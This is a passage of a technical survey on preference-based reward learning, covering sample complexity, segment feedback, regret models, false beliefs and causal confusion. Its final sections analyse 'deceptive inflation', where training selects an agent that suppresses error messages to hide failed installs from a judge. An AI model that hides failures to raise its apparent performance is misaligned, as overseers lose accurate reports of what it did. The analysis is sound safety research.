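For returns between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate functions. The candidates must include the true reward and Q-values and satisfy completeness. Chen and colleagues estimate this is about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs with step-level feedback. The rate is the same for Bradley–Terry comparisons, with a constant that depends on how consistent the user is. If nothing in the environment is random, a simpler algorithm works without completeness or a separate reward model.

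Choosing the reward and Q-values together is essential to the guarantee. Many practical systems fit a reward first and then plan with it, and Chen and colleagues give an example where this fails forever. The agent takes two steps, and only its second action matters. Two rewards are possible:

| | First step | Second step, action A | Second step, action B | Return with A | Return with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
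| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the agent has tried only B, both rewards fit its scores perfectly. If the regression returns the alternative, the planner prefers B, and more runs with B can't reveal the mistake. An algorithm that chooses the reward and the plan together eventually tries A, because the true reward gives it a value of 0.40, and then rules out the alternative. The loss here is only 0.01, and an agent that sometimes acted at random would also try A and correct the mistake. But the example shows why fitting the reward first is risky for an agent that chooses its own data, though safe for Jia and colleagues, whose fixed data already cover both actions.

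Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which trajectory-level feedback needs exponentially many episodes. The agent picks from a huge number of directions in d-dimensional space, one of which, v, is the target. The first step's reward rises as the chosen direction gets closer to v, with a small bonus for v itself. The second step's reward falls by the same amount, not counting the bonus. An agent that sees the reward for each step can tell which directions are closer to v, and needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total, the rise and fall cancel, leaving an average of 0.67 for every wrong direction and 0.78 for v, so it has to try directions one at a time. For d = 100, the construction allows more than 600 million directions.

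The part that cancels is potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy but would have greatly affected how fast the agent found it. The result is consistent with the general bound, because C_cov here is as large as the number of directions.

### Comparing the rates

The powers of H in these papers can't be compared directly because the papers scale returns differently. Ren and Xie let the return grow up to H, while Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1. An error of 1 is small if the return can reach 100, but it is as large as the whole range if the return can only reach 1. Converting from the larger scale to the smaller one divides the number of trajectories needed by H².

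| Result | Range of returns | Trajectories as published | With returns from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, exact scores, fixed data | 0 to 1 | C·H³/ε² | C·H³/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, noisy scores, fixed data | 0 to H | C·H⁴/ε² | C·H²/ε² |
| Lower bound for step-level feedback, fixed data | 0 to H | H³/ε² | H/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues, noisy scores, exploration | 0 to 1 | C_cov·H³/ε² | C_cov·H³/ε² |

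The H⁴ rate for trajectory-level feedback is the best of the three after conversion, although it first looks like the worst. The last column still isn't a ranking, because C covers all policies in one row and only the best policy in another, and C_cov measures something else.

### Feedback on segments

Du and colleagues also study how much it helps to judge each of m equal segments of an episode instead of the whole episode. The benefit depends on whether the user gives labels or sums.

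With good/bad labels, segments can help exponentially. The model is logistic, so a segment with a return of zero earns "good" half the time. The learning regret of their algorithm contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step, and they prove that almost all of this factor is unavoidable in the worst case. For H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, it is 72 billion with one label per episode, 148 with five and 3.5 with twenty. When a long run has a very high return, the user says "good" almost regardless of any single action, so the labels don't distinguish good actions from slightly better ones. Over a short segment the return stays closer to zero, where the labels vary. In simulations with 9 states, 5 actions and 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose.

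The worst case depends on the neutral point staying at zero. In the problem behind the lower bound, every step earns nearly the maximum reward, so all runs look good. A user who called a run "good" only if it beat a typical one would give more informative labels without any segments.

Du and colleagues find that when the feedback on each segment is the sum of its rewards, dividing an episode into more segments barely helps learning. More segments give more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when estimating the return of a whole episode. Their bounds on regret don't depend on the number of segments, m, apart from logarithmic factors. In a small simulation with 3 states and 1,000 episodes, regret hardly changed as m increased from small values, and fell slightly when m was large.

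That conclusion holds if the number of states is small and fixed. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), so they can miss a real benefit. In a chain like the one Ren and Xie use, every step is a new state, so S = H. If each step adds its own noise, step-level feedback requires on the order of H²/ε² runs, while a single sum requires on the order of H³/ε². Segment sums may therefore help more than the simulations suggest in long tasks that keep reaching new states.

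### Where to place the checks

Someone who can check only a few steps also has to decide which ones. Emadi (2026) studies this problem in *The Critical Horizon*, for factories and for language models that reason in many steps. The final result is pass or fail, and the task is to infer from it whether an early step was good. Each later stage makes this harder, because products of different quality can end up looking alike. If each stage preserves at most a fraction η of the information about earlier steps, then at most a fraction η^(H−t) of the information about step t remains at the final step H.

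This gives a critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which n final results can still reveal whether a step was good. The worked examples follow the formula

H_crit ≈ log(nΔ²) / log(1/η)

where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. Emadi considers a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. If η = 0.85, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the process needs at least one intermediate check. If η = 0.90 it is 72, and final tests are enough. By the same formula, with η = 0.85, about 17,000 wafers would cover all 50 stages without a check, but a process of 100 stages would need 57 million.

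Running the process several times from the same point has limited benefit if the outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, any number of runs is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent runs, so a correlation of 0.1 limits the benefit to that of ten independent runs.

The signal's decay starts over at each check, so the step furthest from the next check is the hardest to judge. Emadi proves that when all stages blur the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best for judging the hardest step. When some stages blur it more than others, each check should be as far from the previous one as the amount of data allows, which puts more checks where the signal fades fastest. To keep the amount of data polynomial in H, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H/log H, so the gaps between checks can grow only very slowly as tasks get longer.

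These conclusions depend on η being well below 1. If the robot delivers a parcel to the wrong house and nothing later can hide or undo the mistake, the signal lasts to the end and early checks add much less. Emadi suggests estimating η from how often products move between quality grades at neighbouring stages. The results of Jia and colleagues are consistent with the need for checks, because C grows exponentially with H in this setting.

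Using checks also requires choosing how to combine their results. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time would average 99 out of 100 if the step labels were added up, but it would complete the whole task without an error only 37% of the time. Emadi proposes training on the sum at first, because it is easier to learn from, and, as the agent improves, shifting towards requiring every step to be correct.

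## Do people judge trajectories by summed reward?

Most of the methods and proofs so far assume that people prefer the stretch of behaviour with the higher summed reward. This is plausible for complete runs, where the judge sees how everything turned out. A short clip leaves out what happens next, which the judge may also care about.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so there is no penalty. In the other, the car starts on the verge of a crash and escapes with a scrape, losing some reward. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but they suspect most people would prefer the second.

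### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its segment regret, which is how far the decisions in it fall short of optimal ones. (This is a different quantity from the learning regret in the previous section.) For a segment σ,

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

where the star means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Each term is what the agent gives up by taking that action instead of the best one. The probability of a choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the return.

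If nothing is random, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret(σ) = V\*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V\*(last state)]

The summed reward still counts, but so does the change in the agent's prospects between the start and end of the clip. The car that escapes the crash greatly improves its prospects, and the car that approaches the wall ruins them.

The two models also disagree about single steps of the delivery robot:

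| Clip | Summed reward | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|
| Turning into the quiet street | 2 | 0 |
| Turning into the busy street | 0 | 2 |
| Front door | 1 | 0 |
| Back door | 0 | 1 |

A user who judges by summed reward picks the quiet street over the front door 73% of the time and is indifferent between the busy street and the back door. A user who judges by regret finds no fault with the quiet street or the front door, so they are indifferent between them but pick the back door over the busy street 73% of the time.

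The four complete trips have regrets of 0, 1, 2 and 3. These differ by the same amounts as the trips' returns, so both models predict the same choices. This holds whenever nothing is random and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. The earlier conclusions about comparing complete delivery trips therefore don't depend on which model is right.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are optimal. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The segments that no other segment beats more than half the time are therefore exactly those with only optimal actions, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the person's choices must imply the same optimal actions, and so the same optimal policies.

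The proof holds for people who never misjudge a pair, and for people who make any kind of random error, as long as they pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time. It covers the cases where comparisons of summed reward fail, such as risky actions. In the earlier gamble between winning 11 or losing 10, a user who judges by regret prefers gambling to playing safe, even if the agent loses in the segment they see. If winning is worth only 9, they prefer playing safe, even if the gamble they see wins. Their choices show which action is better, but not how large the prize is.

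A user who judges by regret reveals less about the reward. Potential shaping keeps the gaps in value between actions the same, so it leaves every regret unchanged. Noisy comparisons of short fragments can rule out shaping if people judge by summed reward, but not if they judge by regret. The remaining ambiguity is harmless in one environment, but a designer who wants to reuse the reward on a new street plan can't rely on short fragments to make the reuse safe.

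The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when the judge has little expertise. A chess novice may mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder, and an algorithm that interprets the novice's feedback as regret will then learn to avoid the sacrifice.

### What raters' choices show

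Knox and colleagues tested both models on the comparisons of simulated delivery-vehicle clips described earlier. The raters learned the rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the vehicle, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They designed the task so that raters could easily spot bad driving but would find the best route hard to work out, and so could not always recognise optimal behaviour.

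The regret model predicted the choices better than summed reward did. Its average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the rater's actual choice. The gain over summed reward is modest, and both models leave most of the variation in individual choices unexplained.

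A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same gap in summed reward. Among these, raters tended to favour the clip that improved the vehicle's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which summed reward can't explain.

The difference also affected the policies. When the researchers trained on batches of about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With batches of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often than the summed-reward model. This test gave the summed-reward model an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second round of data only to help it. Without that data, the summed-reward model's policy did worse than random driving.

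Because nothing in the task was random, regret equaled the loss in the vehicle's prospects. The study therefore can't show whether raters judged the quality of the decisions or how well things were going. The two can differ when outcomes are random. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

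### When an algorithm mistakes advantages for rewards

If people do judge by regret, most existing systems misinterpret their feedback. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The usual algorithm fits a number to each step so that the sums over each trajectory explain people's choices. When those choices reflect regret, the numbers that fit are optimal advantages, but the algorithm then trains a policy on them as if they were rewards.

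Treating advantages as rewards does little harm if the advantages are exact, because the optimal policies stay the same. For the delivery robot, the advantages are 0 for the quiet street and the front door, −2 for the busy street and −1 for the back door, so the best trip earns 0 and every other trip earns less. The same is true in any task. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and any worse action has a negative advantage, so no policy can earn more than zero in total, and a policy earns zero only by taking optimal actions.

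The advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping, with each state's potential equal to its optimal value. Ng, Harada and Russell had recommended this potential because it makes learning easy. The agent can tell whether an action is right from its advantage alone, so the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In simulations, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why systems built on summed reward work so well even though they describe people's judgments poorly. The extra training is unnecessary, though, because an agent could just take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

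Numbers estimated from limited data are less safe to add up, because the best action in a state may get a number above or below zero, and these errors accumulate in the sum. The danger comes from loops, stretches of behaviour that end where they began, such as the delivery robot's laps around the block. If errors add more than the cost of a lap to every step, a robot that maximises the sum will again circle forever. A robot that just picks the highest number at each step still takes the quiet street, because the errors raise every action's number equally. If every loop has a negative total, the errors instead push the agent to finish even when it would do better to continue.

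Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 simulated runs across 90 small grid worlds. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total reward around the most rewarding loop predicted which agent did better. Showing what happens after a run ends, the remedy described earlier for runs of different lengths, brought the highest number in each state closer to zero but did not remove the error. All the simulated users judged by regret, so the results apply to real people only as far as the regret model does. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that designers can safely keep assuming people judge by summed reward.

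They also reinterpret the fine-tuning of language models. Treating each answer in a conversation as a complete task is hard to justify if the learned number is a reward. If it is an advantage, choosing the answer with the highest number is correct for the whole conversation. But that requires raters who can tell which answer will serve the rest of the conversation best.

### Changing how people judge

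Designers can also try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in the same kind of delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They tried three methods:

- showing raters the summed reward or regret of each clip
- teaching raters to calculate one of these quantities and practise choosing by it
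- changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers ran two further experiments. In one, they trained raters in the delivery game and then had them judge a different game with a spaceship. In the other, they reworded the question in a version of the delivery game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The table compares each group with raters who did not get the training or the reworded question.

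| Change | Raters per group | Did choices move towards the intended model? | Did the learned reward produce better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | Yes for both models | Yes for both |
| Training | 10 | Yes for both | Yes for regret; worse for summed reward |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes for summed reward; no for regret | Yes for both |
| New question | 9 | Slightly for summed reward; not significantly for regret | Yes for both |
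| New question, game with chance | 10 | Not significantly for either intended model | Yes for prospects; mixed for regret |

In the last row, "prospects" means the rewards in the clip plus the change in the vehicle's expected future reward, including any luck. To encourage raters to judge this way, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but the question moved choices significantly towards the regret model instead. Designers therefore can't assume a question will have the effect they intend. With about ten people per group, the smaller effects in the table are uncertain.

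Training people to calculate regret may also have been too tiring. Raters who learned it and then moved to the spaceship game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. They also had less room to improve, since in that game even untrained raters fitted the regret model better than raters trained on summed reward fitted the summed-reward model.

The second row shows that a better fit doesn't guarantee a better policy. Training made people follow the summed-reward model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to information that comparisons of summed reward can't contain, even when people make them faithfully.

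The researchers maintain that these methods change how people express their goals without changing the goals. That claim is reasonable within the experiments, because every rater had learned the same reward from the researchers and most of the learned policies came closer to the correct answer it defined. Asking about immediate outcomes and asking about decisions can then be two ways of measuring the same thing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer, because questions about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while questions about decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

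The claim is harder to defend for a user with goals of their own, such as the delivery user who forgives one wrong turn but not two. If a designer trains this user to add up a fixed penalty for each wrong turn, their answers will fit the algorithm better but no longer show what they care about. The designer can't detect this loss by checking how well the model predicts the user's choices, because the training improves prediction by removing the pattern that the model couldn't explain. Designers would need a separate check, such as asking untrained users whether they like the resulting behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite research that treats human feedback as a survey, in which the answers depend partly on how one asks.

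### Separating goals from beliefs

A person who judges a clip by what they expect to happen next may expect the wrong thing. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows the robot taking one step towards the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Someone who mistakenly believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, may prefer the first clip.

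Suppose this belief is false and the learning algorithm has an accurate model of the grid. If the algorithm assumes that the person judges by regret with correct beliefs, it must infer that they want something at the left edge, when their feedback actually came from the false belief.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a score that keeps the two apart, called the bootstrapped return:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

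Here r is the person's reward, and V(s_T) is their estimate, possibly inaccurate, of the future reward from the clip's last state. The algorithm fits r and V together, then trains the agent only on r.

It can tell them apart because r counts at every step, while V counts only where the clip ends. Suppose the delivery user wrongly believes that a parcel locker worth 10 stands at the end of the quiet street. They would score three clips as follows:

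| Clip | Score |
|---|---|
| Quiet street only | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Front door only, starting at the end of the quiet street | 1 |
| Quiet street, then front door | 2 + 1 = 3 |

If the quiet street itself were worth 12, the full trip would score 13. It scores 3, so the extra 10 points must come from what the person expected to happen after the first clip.

The second clip is essential because, if every clip began at the depot, a reward of 12 for the street and −9 for the front door would explain the scores equally well. The method also fails if the user subtracts the value of the starting position, as the regret model implies. They would then score the three clips 0, −9 and −9. These scores are consistent with a sum of rewards, so they give no evidence that the user has a false belief.

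Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version. They assume that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first. The person may imagine the wrong future but must imagine it consistently, and the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these conditions, some pair of r and V fits the person's preferences, and the r in any pair that fits expresses their goals.

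The next table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals after unlimited comparisons. The entries for people who judge by regret are for an agent that knows how the environment works.

| How the person judges | Algorithm assumes summed reward | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
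| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

Assuming the bootstrapped return is the safest choice in this table, because summed reward is the special case where V is zero everywhere. But learning both the reward and V takes more data than learning the reward alone. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, that many comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours, for a grid of only 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's expectations then cancelled out.

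Nobody has tested this separation on real people with known false beliefs. There is some evidence that expectations get into learned rewards. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the networks of Christiano and colleagues gave reward for events that people merely anticipated. The method also depends on whether people discount a clip for starting from a good position, which is still unknown.

### Judgements that depend on history

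All these models still assume that the person's choices depend on a reward for each step. Someone can rank complete trajectories consistently without having such a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can assign a number, called a utility, to every finite trajectory. But the theorem doesn't connect the utilities of trajectories that share steps, and the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. A utility breaks down into rewards for single steps only if the person's preferences meet a further condition, roughly that the past doesn't affect how they rank what comes next.

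The user who forgives one wrong turn violates that condition. Suppose they value a day of two deliveries at 10 if it includes at most one wrong turn and at 0 if it includes two. If all combinations of right and wrong turns are equally common, the step reward that fits best subtracts 5 for each wrong turn. Now suppose the robot will take a wrong turn on each delivery unless it makes a detour, and each detour lowers the day's value to the user by 7. The best plan is to make one detour, for a total of 10 − 7 = 3. A robot that maximizes the fitted reward makes no detours, because each would subtract 7 to avoid losing 5, so the day has a value of 0 to the user.

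If the robot's state includes a counter for wrong turns, a penalty of 10 for the second one expresses this user's preferences exactly. But if the designers don't know what the user keeps track of, the algorithm would have to learn a separate utility for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, offer a compromise. A ranking is compatible with many different utilities, and some are closer to a sum of step rewards than others. Their algorithm chooses a compatible utility and a step reward together, looking for a pair in which the summed reward closely approximates the utility. They also bound how much worse a policy can be for having been trained on the approximation. If the bound is small, the designer can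 use ordinary planning methods even though the step reward doesn't exactly describe the user's judgements. A large bound is a warning that those judgements depend on history in a way that matters.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that an optimal policy can exist even when no reward function expresses the user's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, in its model of pairwise preferences, policies that depend only on the current state can be optimal even among policies that use the full history. These results concern which policies exist, and an algorithm still has to find them from a limited number of judgements.

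### Trips that the user cannot compare

Sometimes a user can't rank two trajectories. For example, a user who wants deliveries to be both quiet and fast might find that neither a quiet, slow trip nor a noisy, fast one is better. Many systems discard such answers.

Recording the two trips as equally good would be wrong. Suppose the quiet trip also ends at a slightly better door. If the trips had been equal, this improvement would make the quiet one better, but the user may still be unable to choose. A single number for each trip can't represent that. Drago and colleagues therefore give each trajectory a separate number for each objective. One trajectory is better than another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If each is better on a different objective, they are incomparable.

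Any consistent set of such judgements can be represented this way, but finding the fewest objectives needed is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Drago and colleagues give a fast method that may use more objectives than necessary.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, the same group turns "incomparable" into a fourth possible answer, alongside preferring either trajectory and calling them equal. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each answer a score:

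- first is better: half the sum of the differences across objectives
- second is better: minus half that sum
- equal: a constant α
- incomparable: γ · √d · (standard deviation of the differences) + β

where d is the number of objectives, γ is how sensitive the user is to conflict, and α and β are their general tendencies to give the last two answers. The probability of an answer is exp(its score) divided by the sum of that quantity over all four answers.

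For example, let α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the first trip is better by 2 on quietness and worse by 2 on speed, the user calls the pair incomparable 53% of the time and chooses each trip 13% of the time. If the first trip is better by 2 on both, the user chooses it 73% of the time and calls the pair incomparable 10% of the time. An algorithm that discarded the "incomparable" answers would lose the information that the objectives conflict.

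What unlimited answers reveal depends on the number of objectives, even if the comparisons are varied enough:

| Objectives | What the answers determine | What the designer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| One | The reward | The best policy |
| Two | The sum of the objectives, and each objective except for its name and the strength of the conflict | The best policy for the sum; every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones |
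| Three or more | The sum, but infinitely many versions of the separate objectives | The best policy for the sum; good trade-offs for weightings close to equal |

With three objectives, policies for more unequal weightings may fall short of a true trade-off by a bounded amount. With more than three objectives, the researchers have no useful guarantee for such weightings. Even with two, the algorithm may miss some trade-offs the user would accept.

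The best policy for the sum is always recoverable because the model assumes that clear preferences depend on the sum, so that policy also deserves some caution. A user who calls a quiet trip and a fast trip incomparable hasn't agreed to any particular trade-off between quietness and speed. A designer could instead show the user several of the recovered trade-offs and let them choose.

Learning from these answers is also harder. The group proves that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss, which is a bowl-shaped loss that an algorithm can reliably minimise by moving downhill. The algorithm may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best, and the possible error grows the more often the user answers "incomparable". The group found a way to reach the best solution for two objectives, but the problem remains open for three. They have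 illustrated the method only in a small grid world. With real users, the designer would also have to distinguish people who see a conflict from people who are confused by the clips, since both might answer "incomparable".

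## Why can a reward that fits the feedback still train a bad policy?

Designers usually check a learned reward by holding back some of the user's comparisons and counting how many the reward predicts correctly. A reward can pass this test and still train a policy the user would reject. The test covers only the kind of trajectories the user judged, and only what the user noticed about them. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be behaviour that nobody has judged.

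### Wrong cues

Suppose that in the delivery user's comparisons, all the quiet streets had trees and none of the noisy ones did. A reward for trees would predict the user's choices as well as a reward for quiet, but a robot trained on it would take noisy avenues in a district where those have trees too. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learned reward relies on something that merely accompanies what the user wants.

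*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program that knew the true reward compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The trajectories ranged from expert to completely random behaviour. The researchers fitted a reward network to these comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, tested it on 1,770 comparisons of other trajectories, and trained a policy on the learned reward.

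| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one (45 against 3.4 in the reaching task, for example), so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain these failures.

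In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movements had slightly higher rewards in the data, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This barely affected its predictions for ordinary trajectories. But a policy can move the arm far faster than anything in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

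Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in the feeding task from 6% to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. When the simulated user made occasional mistakes, adding comparisons even seemed to make the policies worse. In a simulated running task, however, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse policy once there were at least 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could read directly.

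*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in simulated tasks where a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. When the task was to pick up the cube, a standard learned reward predicted 98% of new comparisons correctly while the colours stayed the same, and 54% after the researchers swapped them. When the network worked from camera images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly following colour.

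No comparison within one of these tasks separates size from colour, so adding more comparisons can't show which one matters. The researchers also trained a reward on two tasks together, one with a large red cube and one with a large blue cube, which provides some evidence against colour. Even so, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised the reward's accuracy on swapped colours in the picking task only from 57% to 69%. Accuracy reached 91% when each comparison came with a stated reason.

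Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that comparisons can show which of two features a user cares about only if the features sometimes occur apart, and that many comparisons may be needed if they rarely do. Their test used language-model answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and a simulated user who gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. On answers for which the two scores tended to move in opposite directions, the learned rewards were 64.5% accurate when the scores had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% accurate when their correlation had been 0.9. On new examples that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the problem isn't limited to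 artificially extreme cases.

Which trajectories the user compares can therefore matter more than how many they compare. For the delivery company, a few comparisons between treeless quiet streets and noisy avenues would help more than thousands from the original district.

### Events that the judge does not see

Users often see only part of what an agent does. For example, a language-model agent may run commands in the background and show the user only a short log. Lang and colleagues model a judge who sees part of a trajectory, forms a belief about the rest, and compares trajectories by their apparent return, which is the return the judge expects under that belief. If a given state always looks the same to the judge, an algorithm that assumes the judge saw everything will learn the apparent return, up to a constant, instead of the true return.

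In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers gives a reward of 1, and installing CUDA gives a further 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA gives −5, or −6 if the agent hides the failure by suppressing error messages. When the log ends after the drivers, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5.

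Suppose CUDA installs half the time, and the judge suspects a hidden failure behind half of these short logs. The judge then values a short log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. An agent that suppresses errors produces a visible success worth 11 half the time and a short log otherwise, so its apparent return is (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Its true return is (11 − 5)/2 = 3. The table also covers an installation that succeeds 10% of the time, with a judge who suspects a hidden failure behind 90% of short logs.

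| Behaviour | 50% success, 50% suspicion: true return | Apparent return | 10% success, 90% suspicion: true return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the more trusting judge, training selects the agent that hides errors, even though logging them gives a higher true return. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to the best policy if its apparent return is higher and the judge overestimates its return by more on average. Here the average overestimate is 0 for the best policy and 1.5 for the agent that hides errors. Training no longer favors hiding errors once the judge suspects that more than five sixths of short logs conceal a failure.

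With the more suspicious judge, the best choice is to stop, but a short log looks terrible because it could be hiding a failure. Training therefore selects an agent that tries an installation that will probably fail and logs the failure openly. This is overjustification. On average, the judge underestimates this policy less than it underestimates the best policy, but this policy's true return is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead or impress.

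Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training picks a worse policy over the best one, at least one of the two problems must be present. The reason is a simple identity:

apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, its return must be overestimated more, or underestimated less, than the best policy's. More comparisons of the same logs don't help, because they only bring the learned reward closer to the apparent return.

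A designer who knows what the judge believes can include those beliefs in the preference model, but some ambiguity may remain. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their returns, which is 11. Both returns could be 11, or success could return 1 with errors logged and 21 with errors suppressed. Suppose the second pair is correct, the chance of success is 50%, and failure returns −4 with errors logged and −5 with errors suppressed. Then the expected return is (21 − 5)/2 = 8 for an agent that hides errors and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 for one that logs them. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policy is best.

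In a simulation with the more trusting judge, a method given the judge's exact beliefs still learned to hide errors. With the more suspicious judge, it learned to stop. Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the same ambiguity was present.

In other cases the ambiguity disappears. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, and the default log shows no message when NumPy installs successfully. A log that ends after Python could mean either that NumPy is installed or that the agent stopped. But other runs with unambiguous logs reveal the value of stopping, and the value of a silent installation then follows from the judge's average. The method that knew the judge's beliefs found the best policy in both versions of this task. When no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the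 inferred returns.

Finding out what real judges believe is harder. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further but still assumes the designer can specify a belief model that covers the true one.

### Events that the learner does not see

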